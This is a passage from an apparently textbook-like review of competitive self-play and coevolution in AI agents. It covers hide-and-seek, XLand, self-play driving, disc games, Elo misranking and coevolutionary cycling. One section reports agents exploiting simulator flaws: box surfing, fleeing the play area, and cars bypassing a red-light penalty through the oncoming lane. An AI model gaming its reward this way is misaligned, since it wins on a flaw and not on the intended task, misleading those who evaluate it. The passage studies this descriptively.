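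Count-based exploration therefore worked well only when a person had chosen which features of the world to count, while hide-and-seek needed no such choice. But movement is a crude measure, since an agent can push boxes around without building anything. The comparison also changed both the reward and the opponents, so it doesn't show how far hiders would have progressed against seekers that had stopped learning.

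In other tests with the same competitive reward, the number of stages depended on the simulated environment. With random walls, all six stages appeared, even in one-on-one games with a fixed number and shape of boxes. Without walls, full teams reached four stages and single agents reached only two. In some of these runs, the hiders carried boxes around as shields and never built forts.

The agents' progress also depended on the scale and design of their training. In one test, the standard set-up needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Training with half as much data in each learning update worked almost as well, but with a quarter or less the agents never reached that stage. During training, a second network estimated each agent's future reward from the complete state of the world, including objects the agent could not see. When the researchers hid those objects from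 this network too, the agents never got beyond ramp use on the same computing budget.

The skills also appeared under a reward other than the hide-and-seek one. In a variant, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

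### Whether hide-and-seek taught anything else

To test whether the skills were useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with others trained by count-based exploration and with agents that started from scratch.

| Task | Effect of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Report how many boxes went left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than exploration training |
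| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because building a shelter is the task most like building a fort. First-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use tools, also did about as well on the construction tasks as agents from later stages. Memory did improve in later stages of hide-and-seek. Sixth-stage agents scored 20 percent higher than first-stage agents on the task of locking a box and returning. But the ability to count hidden boxes was strongest in the first stage and then declined.

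Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks learned useful representations of the world, but that their skills were tied too closely to the original game to separate and reuse. If so, agents can learn a long series of strategies and become much better at a game while improving only slightly at anything else.

### Training on many games at once

Varying the game can produce more general skills. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind agents trained on 700,000 different games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each game has up to three players, each with a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Players earn a point for every time step in which their goal is met. Some games are purely competitive, some are cooperative and others mix the two.

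The training system kept changing the mix of tasks to suit the agents' current performance. It also trained agents in generations, each of which began by imitating the previous one. Older agents remained available as partners and opponents.

The final agent scored at least some reward on every test level that humans could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, though it had never trained on those levels. That is a low standard, but the agent also adapted quickly. About 30 minutes of further training greatly improved its score on a new task, whereas agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

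This is much stronger transfer than in hide-and-seek, although the new games took place in the same kind of world with the same controls. The transfer is also harder to attribute to competition. Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not succeed, and that adapting the tasks to the agents was particularly important. Opponents that were also learning provided some of the variety, but an algorithm chose which tasks the agents practised, much as in POET.

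### Self-play on simulated roads

Most successes of self-play come from games that are zero-sum or nearly so. Driving is probably *general-sum*, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out, because one driver's gain need not be another's loss. Two drivers who meet at a narrow gap may each prefer to go first, but both lose if they crash.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single network with six million parameters controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and it was trained without any human driving data.

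One test left only one lane of a highway open. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion steps they had begun to merge, and after 100 billion every car got through. The finished policy also beat the best specialised systems on three independent driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. All these tests were simulated.

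*TerraZero* (2026) attributes such results to the autocurriculum that self-play creates, but the reward accounts for more of them here than in hide-and-seek. It covered reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying traffic signals and driving smoothly. Each agent received its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Agents couldn't see each other's weights and had to cope with all of these driving styles.

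These random weights seem to matter a great deal. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies trained with up to 100 billion steps of self-play and found that scale alone did not prepare them for traffic that behaved differently from their training partners. It credits the random weights with solving this problem in Apple's system.

The variety of roads in training also affects how well policies drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies that trained on 10 maps and used no human data collided in 47 percent of tests with rule-based traffic. The figure fell to 10 percent with 1,000 maps and 8 percent with 50,000.

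*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a smaller project that used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its networks were a tenth the size of Apple's and had at most 630 years of driving experience. On one standard set of routes, they scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's policy.

The researchers then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never crashed, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. Hiding the give-way lines changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned through self-play to avoid each other, but not the human rule about who goes first. Copies of one policy can drive together without that rule, but human drivers rely on it. Sisask and colleagues also found that their policies relied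 too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

These policies receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to infer from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains policies that drive from images. These policies improved steadily with more experience, and after light adaptation of the visual system, their driving skills carried over from simulation to benchmarks with real-world observations. This is a harder test of transfer than a new game in the same simulator, though the task is still driving.

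### What the environment permits

In all these experiments, other agents made it worthwhile to learn skills that would otherwise have brought little reward, but the simulator determined which skills were possible. *Neural MMO* (2019), which describes a simulated world for large populations of agents, calls competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". The hide-and-seek runs without walls support this description, because competition did not produce a long series of strategies in a world that offered few of them.

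Competing agents can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that gave them free energy. He also had to design the starting positions so that tall creatures could not win just by falling onto the cube. Box surfing depended on a similar oversight, and some hiders learned to run out of the play area behind a shield of boxes.

The driving agents in Tartu lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so they sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Competition adds pressure to find flaws in the simulator as well as skills that would work elsewhere, because an agent gets the same reward for winning by either.

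## Non-transitivity: when there is no best agent

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy countered the one before it, but that alone does not make the later agents better overall, as rock-paper-scissors illustrates. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes games in which agents that each beat the previous one become stronger overall from games in which they need not.

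### Transitive, monotonic and cyclic games

Balduzzi and colleagues consider zero-sum games that are also *symmetric*, meaning that both players have the same options. As in the meta-game, an agent is a whole policy. The function $\phi(v,w)$ gives the result for agent $v$ against agent $w$. It is positive if $v$ tends to win, negative if $v$ tends to lose and zero if they are evenly matched, and $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. For example, $\phi(v,w)$ could be the probability that $v$ wins minus one half, or the logarithm of the odds that $v$ wins.

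A game is *transitive* in their sense if every agent has a rating $f$, and the result is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

If A, B and C have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, then A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 4. An agent that gains a point against one opponent gains a point against all of them, so it doesn't matter which one it trains against.

In a *monotonic* game, the result is an increasing function $\sigma$ of that difference:

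$$\phi(v,w) = \sigma\big(f(v) - f(w)\big).$$

A game that follows Elo's formula is transitive if $\phi$ measures the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is proportional to the difference in Elo ratings. If $\phi$ measures the probability of winning instead, the game is only monotonic, because that probability levels off as the difference grows.

Because of this levelling off, a learner gains more from the evenly matched opponents that self-play provides. An extra 100 Elo points raise its expected score by 14 percentage points against an equal, but only from 99.0 to 99.4 percent against an opponent 800 points weaker, which gives a learning algorithm almost no signal to learn from.

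"Transitive" often means only that the game has no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo can misrank players even in such a game. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 60 percent of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95 percent of the time. Player 1 is the best because it is favored against both opponents. But player 2 wins 67.5 percent of its games overall, so Elo ratings fitted to a full round of matches rank player 2 first.

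A game is *cyclic* if every agent's results average out to zero over the set $W$ of all agents:

$$\int_W \phi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Rock-paper-scissors meets the definition when all three moves have equal weight. If the set contained two copies of scissors, rock's average payoff would be above zero, so the definition requires fixing the mix of opponents in advance.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average result against all agents. The transitive part of the result between two agents is the difference in their ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

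### What self-play takes for granted

Each successful round of self-play produces an agent that beats the previous one. In a transitive or monotonic game, the new agent must then have a higher rating than the previous one, so the newest agent has the highest rating and beats all its ancestors. Self-play therefore relies on the assumption that, as Balduzzi and colleagues put it, local improvements imply global ones.

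Their *disc game* shows how badly the assumption can fail. Each agent is a point $v = (v_1, v_2)$ in a disc, and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

This equals $|v|\,|w| \sin\alpha$, where $|v|$ and $|w|$ are the agents' distances from the centre and $\alpha$ is the angle from $v$ counterclockwise to $w$. An agent beats every opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The margin is largest when $v$ and $w$ are at right angles. An agent at the centre ties with everybody. Every opponent has a mirror image on the opposite side of the centre, and the result against that image is exactly reversed, so all agents average zero and the game is cyclic.

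Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) show in *Disc Game Dynamics* that a suitable change of coordinates turns essentially any symmetric zero-sum game into a sum of disc games. In their example, strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal compete against one another, and a single disc game accounted for 90 percent of the variation in results.

Place three agents, A, B and C, at the same distance $r$ from the centre, each 120 degrees counterclockwise from the one before. Then

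$$\phi(A,B) = r^2 \sin 120^\circ = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,r^2 \approx 0.87\,r^2,$$

and B beats C, and C beats A, by the same margin. If $\phi$ is the logarithm of the odds, each agent wins 70 percent of its games against the next when $r = 1$, and 97 percent when $r = 2$.

### A spiral of victories

Suppose an agent in the disc trains against a frozen copy of itself, $w$. The change that improves its result fastest is a move in the direction $(w_2, -w_1)$, a quarter turn clockwise from the copy's own direction. Since the agent and its copy start at the same point, a training step of size $\eta$ gives

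$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \eta\,(v_2, -v_1).$$

Each step moves the agent at a right angle to the line from the centre, so by Pythagoras its distance from the centre grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The agent beats its previous version by $\eta |v|^2$, which is always positive, so every step looks like an improvement.

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step turns the agent by 5.7 degrees and takes it 0.5 percent further out. Starting at distance 1, it progresses as follows:

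| Step | Total turn | Distance from centre | Sum of margins over predecessors | Result against the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 91° | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| 31 | 177° | 1.17 | 3.61 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 183° | 1.17 | 3.75 | −0.06 |
| 48 | 274° | 1.27 | 6.12 | −1.27 |
| 63 | 360° | 1.37 | 8.72 | −0.01 |
| 64 | 365° | 1.37 | 8.90 | 0.13 |

From step 32 to step 63, the agent loses to the version it started from, although it has beaten its predecessor at every step. In a transitive game, the last two columns would be identical. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that, in general, the sum of the gains from each step need not predict the final advantage. Here the sum keeps rising while the agent moves in a circle.

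The outward drift doesn't make the agent better either. An agent twice as far from the centre beats some opponents by twice as much, but it also loses to the others by twice as much. Its *exploitability*, the most any opponent can win from it, therefore grows with every step. The only agent that can't be exploited is at the centre, and self-play moves steadily away from it.

Much of the drift comes from the size of the steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, a full turn takes about 628 steps and adds only 3 percent to the distance, compared with 37 percent for $\eta = 0.1$. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solved the case of infinitely small steps, in which the agent follows an exact circle. In a disc of radius 2, the agent in the table would reach the rim after about 140 steps and could then only circle.

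### How a sample of agents can hide a cycle

After its first 31 steps, the agent in the table has 32 versions, counting the starting one. If a researcher played them all against one another, the later version would win all 496 pairings, and nothing in the results would suggest a cycle.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that such a sample contains no cycle if its agents all fit within one half of the disc, and that if the agents surround the centre, they can all be arranged in a ring in which each beats the next. Some samples even look transitive in the strict sense. For example, agents with $v_1 = 1$ lie on a straight line, and the disc game formula reduces to $\phi(v,w) = w_2 - v_2$, a difference in ratings.

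Ten agents placed in random directions on the disc would almost always reveal the cycle. The chance that they all lie within one half of the disc, where no cycle appears, is less than 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for three agents. Self-play doesn't sample at random, because each new agent is close to the last. Dozens of snapshots from one training run can therefore be weaker evidence of transitivity than a few agents from separate runs.

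The problem extends beyond the disc game. A researcher who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues note that any agent that looks inferior might be part of a cycle researchers have only partly observed, and that no finite sample can rule this out without further assumptions about the game. Researchers who train language models on games face the same difficulty. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that strategic cycling can make progress in multi-agent games hard to measure, and recommends evaluating whole populations.

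### Populations that tie but differ in skill

Even without a best agent, one group of agents can be more useful than another. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with rings of three agents, like A, B and C above, at different distances from the centre. For example, an inner ring might lie at distance 1 and an outer ring at distance 2.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks among a ring's three agents at random ties on average with every opponent. In this game, that is because the three agents' positions average to the centre. The outer ring therefore has no advantage at equilibrium.

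If the opponent always plays the inner B, the inner A beats it by 0.87 and the outer A by 1.73. Agents on the outer ring are therefore better at exploiting a predictable opponent. This helps only a player who can tell which opponent it faces, since the outer A also loses more heavily to an agent that counters it.

Balduzzi and colleagues also imagine adding an option that always forces a tie, such as a fourth move in rock-paper-scissors that draws with everything. The equilibrium would then be trivial to find, but a player who always used the new move would have learned nothing about the other three. Competition could also keep producing agents that are better at exploiting weak opponents, even if the result at equilibrium never changes. The training methods in the same paper aim to expand a population in this way.

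### Three causes of going in circles

*Cyclic payoffs* are a property of the game. In the disc game, no agent beats all the others, so no change in the training method can produce one that does.

A *rotating learning rule* is a property of the training algorithm. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analysed a broad family of rules under which each player favours the moves that would have earned the most so far, with a penalty that usually discourages relying on a single move. For continuous-time learning in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every available move, such as rock-paper-scissors, they proved that players who follow these rules almost always return repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to their starting strategies. The average of their strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, but the strategies themselves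 keep circling. Similar rotation can occur between the two competing networks of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images.

Other learning rules settle down even when the payoffs are the same. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared several rules on rock-paper-scissors. It measured exploitability as the sum of what a best response could win from each of the two players, so the worst possible value is 2. After 5,000 steps, plain gradient self-play had an exploitability of 1.999, while an *optimistic* rule had 0.0004. The optimistic rule assumes that the payoffs will keep changing as they just did, so it replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$.

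The same correction makes the agent spiral inwards in the disc game. With $\eta = 0.1$, the agent's distance from the centre soon shrinks by about 0.5 percent per step, whereas plain self-play would increase it by 0.5 percent. The agent approaches the centre, where no opponent can exploit it and it beats none of them. A better learning rule can therefore stop the circling, but the game still has no best agent.

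Savcı also trained agents by plain self-play on board games and measured how often a newly trained opponent beat them. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the opponent's win rate fell from 52 percent after 250 updates to 28 percent after 1,000. In Connect Four it fell only from 90 to 82 percent, and Savcı attributes the difference to cycling. But a win rate that barely falls is weak evidence of cycling, because agents can remain easy to beat for other reasons. In Hex the win rate stayed at 93 percent, which Savcı attributes to a learner too weak for the game. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that progress can stall even in transitive games, because of local minima or a network too limited to represent a good policy.

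*Forgetting* is a failure of the learner. A chess program may lose its skill in an opening that its current opponents never play, and then lose to an old version that still plays it. The program can see which opening it faces, so the rules allow one policy to handle both the old opening and the new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player has to choose before seeing the opponent's move, and better memory would not help because no single move beats both rock and scissors.

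Descriptions of self-play often fail to separate these causes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, describes cyclic behaviour in which agents may forget how to play well against their earlier versions. The disc-game agent has no such skill to forget, because from step 33 onwards no point in the disc beats all of the agent's earlier versions. Even a perfect record of those versions could not produce an agent that beats them all. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also solved a version in which the agent trains against the average of all its earlier versions, and it still spirals outwards until it reaches the rim.

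Forgetting can also produce results that look like cyclic payoffs. Three versions of a chess program that have each forgotten a different opening might beat one another in a ring, even though a single program could beat all three. One way to tell the difference is to train a new policy against all the stored agents at once. If it learns to beat them all, the payoffs did not make the cycle unavoidable.

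## The argument that competitive learning stagnates

In the 1990s, researchers began to evolve populations against one another, a method called *coevolution*. Many of their experiments went round in circles, and they developed an argument that explains why:

1. Training rewards an agent only for beating its present opponents.
2. These victories need not add up to greater skill.
3. Agents lose abilities that their present opponents no longer test.
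4. Learners therefore keep dropping and rediscovering the same strategies, with no lasting gain.

The disc game illustrates the second premise in the abstract. An experiment with small wheeled robots produced the whole pattern in a physical task.

### Predators and prey that went in circles

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) set two robots against each other in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could move twice as fast, but its infrared sensors reached only three or four centimetres. The predator scored a point if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey did. A small neural network set each robot's wheel speeds, and evolution adjusted the network's connection weights.

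The main runs simulated populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolving for 100 generations. Each robot faced the best opponents from the ten previous generations, and the best 20 robots in each population each produced five mutated offspring. Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robots of every generation against the best opponents of every generation. On average over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones.

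The robots kept returning to the same four kinds of strategy:

- Prey that wait by a wall lose to predators that chase them.
- Predators that chase lose to prey that keep moving fast.
- Fast prey lose to predators that hold their ground and strike when the prey comes close.
- Predators that hold their ground lose to prey that wait by a wall.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98. The predators first held their ground in generation 10, gave this up after 28 generations and returned to it in generation 57.

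The prey also found a mixed strategy of circling until a predator came near and then running. In principle this could work against both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors on their rear left and rear right, so they sometimes noticed the predator too late. Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and left the other settings alone. With this change, both populations improved over the generations. The original cycle was therefore due at least partly to the prey's poor senses, not only to the payoffs of chasing and fleeing.

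### Rewards for beating present opponents

Counting wins is convenient because it doesn't require a definition of skill. In tennis, for example, it is much easier to count a player's wins than to say what makes a good player (Cartlidge, 2004, *Rules of Engagement*). But an agent's score, and even its rank among its peers, can change sharply when its opponents change (*Governing Strategic Dynamics*, 2025).

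This premise describes the training method correctly, but present opponents can be very good tests. In 1990 Hillis evolved *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of 16 numbers in order. Cartlidge recounts that with randomly chosen test lists, the best network that evolved needed 64 comparisons, partly because most networks soon sorted most of the lists. When Hillis let the lists evolve too, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort, the best network needed 61, one more than the best known solution. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on any opponent, so this was real progress.

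Current opponents are useless as tests when they are all too strong or all too weak. In this situation, called *disengagement*, one side wins every game and the other gets no signal to learn from. The adversary that walled off the goal in a maze left the agent without a signal in this way.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied such failures in games simple enough that a player's ability is obvious. In the first, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. In *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture on these experiments, Noble describes two populations of 25 players that evolve against each other. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player faced 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each faced only one.

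Suppose one population has numbers between 60 and 70, and the other between 40 and 50. Every player in the first population beats every player in the second, so a 70 scores no better than a 60, and a 50 no better than a 40. Selection has no score differences to act on within either population, and both drift. Facing 15 opponents helps when the populations still overlap, because a player that beats two of them outscores one that beats only one. With a single opponent, every score is 0 or 1, and small differences between players rarely affect their scores. This game is perfectly transitive, so learners can stagnate without any cycle in the payoffs.

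### Victories that lower the score

In Watson and Pollack's other games, each player has several numbers, and higher is better for all of them. In one version, the number on which two players are most similar decides the contest. For example, (7, 4) beats (6, 6), because the first numbers differ by only 1 and the second by 2, and 7 is higher than 6. A learner can go on winning in this way while it gets steadily worse:

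| Step | New player | Deciding number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 6) | | 12 |
| 1 | (7, 4) | First: 7 against 6 | 11 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | Second: 5 against 4 | 10 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | First: 6 against 5 | 9 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | Second: 4 against 3 | 8 |
| 5 | (5, 2) | First: 5 against 4 | 7 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | Second: 3 against 2 | 6 |

After six victories, each over its immediate predecessor, both of the learner's numbers have halved. The game also contains cycles: (4, 4) beats (3, 6), which beats (6, 5), which beats (4, 4). In the experiment, each player had ten numbers, and Noble reports that selection lowered the players' true quality by more than random drift could explain.

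*Over-specialisation* occurs when the number on which two players differ most decides the contest. Then (80, 25, 25) beats (50, 50, 50), although its total is lower (130 against 150). Noble reports that with ten numbers, populations specialised in a few at a time and no all-round players evolved. Cartlidge's tennis players could also over-specialise. If their opponents react slowly, hitting the ball harder wins matches, and power may increase generation after generation while accuracy and stamina decline. Bansal's wrestlers, which struggled against unfamiliar opponents after very long training, seem to be an example from reinforcement learning.

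Victories often add up even in a game with cycles, and the premise is only that they need not. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed about the simplest learner possible, which makes a random change of length at most 1 to its current position and keeps the change if the new version beats the old one. They proved that the learner's long-run direction is the average of all the changes that win. The learner wanders at random if this average is zero and otherwise moves steadily in that direction, although in some games this takes it to positions that lose to its earlier versions.

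In the two-number game in the table, half of the winning changes lower the total, by 0.35 on average, and the other half raise it, by 0.85 on average. Each change the learner keeps therefore raises the total by about 0.25 on average. All six changes in the table lower the total, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening.

This doesn't contradict the decline that Noble reports, because Funes and Pujals studied a single learner with two unlimited numbers, while the experiment had populations with ten limited ones. But it shows that cyclic payoffs alone don't determine whether a learner stagnates. Funes and Pujals also found that in a limited space, the same kind of learner may approach the best position without ever settling there.

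### Abilities that go untested

The robots show how quickly an untested ability can disappear. Eight binary digits encoded each connection weight, and each digit had a 2 percent chance of mutating in every generation. If a weight matters only against a kind of opponent that has vanished, selection no longer preserves it, and the chance that all eight digits go 15 generations without mutating is only 9 percent. Reinforcement learning produces similar forgetting through a different mechanism. The same weights are used in many situations, so an update that helps against current opponents can damage the response to earlier ones.

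An ability can survive, however, if other strategies still depend on it. Both kinds of predator in the robot experiment had to track the prey, so selection continued to favor tracking as the population switched between them. Whether agents forget also depends on the algorithm. Benford and Lehre developed a way to prove when a coevolutionary algorithm will or won't reliably keep a Nash equilibrium it has found. Researchers can also keep testing old abilities by pitting agents against stored past opponents, which reduced the cycling in Nolfi and Floreano's original set-up.

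### Stagnation without movement

Learners can also stop changing while they are still bad at the game. Suppose two programs have learned to repeat their moves until the game ends in a draw. If one tries a single risky advance, it will usually lose because it has not learned how to follow up the advance, so both keep drawing. Researchers call this a *mediocre stable state*, and sometimes *collusion*, although the programs need not intend to cooperate. It is an example of the mutual local optimum that Dawkins and Krebs described.

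Ficici and Pollack investigated the problem in 1998 with a guessing game. One population generated strings of binary digits, and two others tried to predict them. The generators did well if the "friendly" predictors guessed right and the "hostile" ones guessed wrong. The game needs both kinds of predictor, because a generator with only friendly predictors could print nothing but zeros and they would all score well, while one with only hostile predictors could become so unpredictable that they had nothing to learn from.

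*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites this work on the difficulty of avoiding both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates. It also cites a 2019 study by Moran and Pollack, in which complexity grew more with a mixture of cooperation and competition.

Researchers who watch only the results of current games may struggle to recognise any of these failures:

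| Failure | What happens | How it looks during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Learners return to earlier strategies | Each side's win rate rises and falls, or stays about level |
| Forgetting | A learner loses an ability it once had | Normal, until an opponent revives an old strategy |
| Disengagement | One side is too strong for the other to learn | One side wins nearly every game |
| Mediocre stability | No small change helps either side | Steady results, as if both sides played perfectly |
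| Over-specialisation | A learner adapts too closely to its rival | A rising win rate against that rival |

Most of these patterns can also occur without stagnation. For example, the win rate would stay level if both sides improved at the same speed.

### A chase that produced better prey

The argument's conclusion holds only if learners who move from one strategy to another without escalation gain nothing lasting. The best evidence against this is in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013). The study used Avida, a program in which digital organisms have genomes made of computer instructions and mutate through copying errors. An organism must collect enough food before it can reproduce, but the researchers wrote no formula to score its behaviour.

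Each run began with nine identical prey that wandered at random over a grid of 251 by 251 cells. In 30 runs, mutations could turn organisms into predators, and in another 30 they could not. The runs lasted about 19,500 prey generations.

Prey that evolved with predators tried a much wider range of behaviour, measured by how often they moved and turned. They also based 9.4 percent of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0 percent for prey without predators. Obstacles in the landscape had no detectable effect on this percentage, so a more complicated landscape was not enough to produce the difference.

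Some of the improvement came without escalation. Attacks on the prey fell by about a third over the run, and kept falling through a long period when the prey's use of sensory information hardly changed. The prey were switching to different ways of avoiding predators, not more complex ones. There was also no arms race in speed, since both sides ended up moving less than at their peak. Wagner and colleagues call this a *strategy chase*.

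Wagner and colleagues then tested how the prey found food. When they stopped the prey from sensing food, those that had evolved with predators lost about 10 percent of their fitness, while those that had evolved without predators were barely affected. They also put prey from both groups together in new worlds without predators. The typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for the typical population from the other group. Its advantage was greater when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate. They suggest that evolution reused the machinery for sensing and fleeing from predators to sense and approach food.

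The experiment compares prey facing evolving predators with prey facing none. A third group, facing predators that could not evolve, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the predators' evolution and how much from their presence. In 27 of the 30 runs, the prey also moved into a range of frequent movement that prey without predators never reached, and stayed there, so they were not just cycling through the same strategies. The experiment therefore shows that prey can improve without escalation, but not that they would learn anything by repeating the same few strategies.

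### When a cycle teaches something general

Some competitive cycles produce no new abilities. Cartlidge describes three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that repeatedly displace one another across a laboratory dish. One produces a poison that kills the second, the second outgrows the third, and the third resists the poison and outgrows the first. Each strain already has the traits it needs, so the cycle changes only how common the strains are and where they live.

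Learners can gain more from a cycle when its strategies share a difficult component that is also useful elsewhere. For Wagner's prey, this component was acting on sensory information. The learner must also be able to keep the component when it changes strategy, and later rounds must require more skill at it than earlier ones. For Nolfi and Floreano's predators, tracking the prey met the first two conditions. But once a predator could track well enough for both strategies, another round of the cycle put little pressure on it to track better.

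The robots' networks were also small, with 20 connections for the prey and 30 for the predators, so a few mutations could turn one strategy into another. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that simple, easily modified strategies may sometimes serve a population better than complex ones that work against every opponent. Cycling could then favour lineages that switch strategies quickly. This ability would be a real adaptation, but no single robot in such a lineage would be good against a wide range of opponents.

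Football teams have far more to improve between changes of strategy. To find out whether their running and passing improved, a researcher would have to test those skills outside the cycle, as Wagner and colleagues did with food.

### A common outcome, not a theorem

The second premise is only that victories need not add up to greater overall capability, so the argument can establish that competitive learners may stagnate, but not that they must. Hillis's sorting networks are a counterexample to the stronger premise that victories never add up.

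Simione and Nolfi wrote in 2019 that competitive coevolution most often led to cycling, and that no earlier experiment of this kind had shown long-term progress against opponents in general. They then achieved such progress with simulated predators and prey by discarding changes that helped against some opponents but hurt against others, so the task itself did not make stagnation inevitable.

A very simple method can also succeed if the game suits it. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) started with a network whose 4,000 weights were all zero. They repeatedly played the current champion against a slightly altered copy and changed the champion's weights when the copy won. This produced a competitive backgammon player without any of Tesauro's learning methods. Besides the dice, Cartlidge mentions that backgammon players can recover from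 a bad position, which may also have helped. Coevolution had not produced such outstanding results in other games.

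## Measuring absolute progress when scores are relative

Suppose that two numbers describe every agent in a game: its skill $s$ and its style, an angle $\theta$. The logarithm of the odds that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ is

$$\phi(i,j) = (s_i - s_j) + \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The skill part is transitive and the style part is cyclic, as in the disc game. A learner starts at skill 0 and angle 0. Each new version turns 120 degrees and loses 0.1 of skill. Its log-odds of beating its predecessor are $-0.1 + \sin 120^\circ = 0.766$, so it wins 68 percent of their games, a lead of 133 Elo points. A researcher who matched each version only with the one before would plot a gain of 399 points after three steps.

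Yet the fourth agent has the same style as the first and 0.3 less skill. It loses to the first agent by 0.3, or 52 Elo points. The full set of results, with each row's log-odds against each column, is:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| Agent 2 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.07 |
| Agent 3 | −1.07 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Agent 4 | −0.30 | −1.07 | 0.77 | 0 |

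In a real game, researchers see only results like these and have to work out whether anything like skill has changed.

### Better against whom?

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on artificial evolution, argues that "progress" has three meanings, depending on which opponents a researcher uses to compare a new agent with its ancestors:

- *Local progress* means doing better against current opponents.
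- *Historical progress* means doing better against all the opponents met so far.
- *Global progress* means doing better against all possible opponents.

Training directly rewards only local progress. In the example, the current opponent is always the previous version. If all possible opponents have styles spread evenly around the circle, the sines cancel and global progress depends on skill alone. The change in average log-odds at each step is then:

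| New agent | Local | Historical | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.10 |
| Agent 3 | +0.77 | −0.53 | −0.10 |
| Agent 4 | +0.77 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

By the last step, the past opponents cover the circle evenly, so the historical measure agrees with the global one. The two measures won't agree if the learner changes slowly. If each version turned only 5 degrees and lost 0.01 of skill, each of the first 32 new agents would beat all its ancestors. The historical measure would rise at every step, while skill fell by a total of 0.32.

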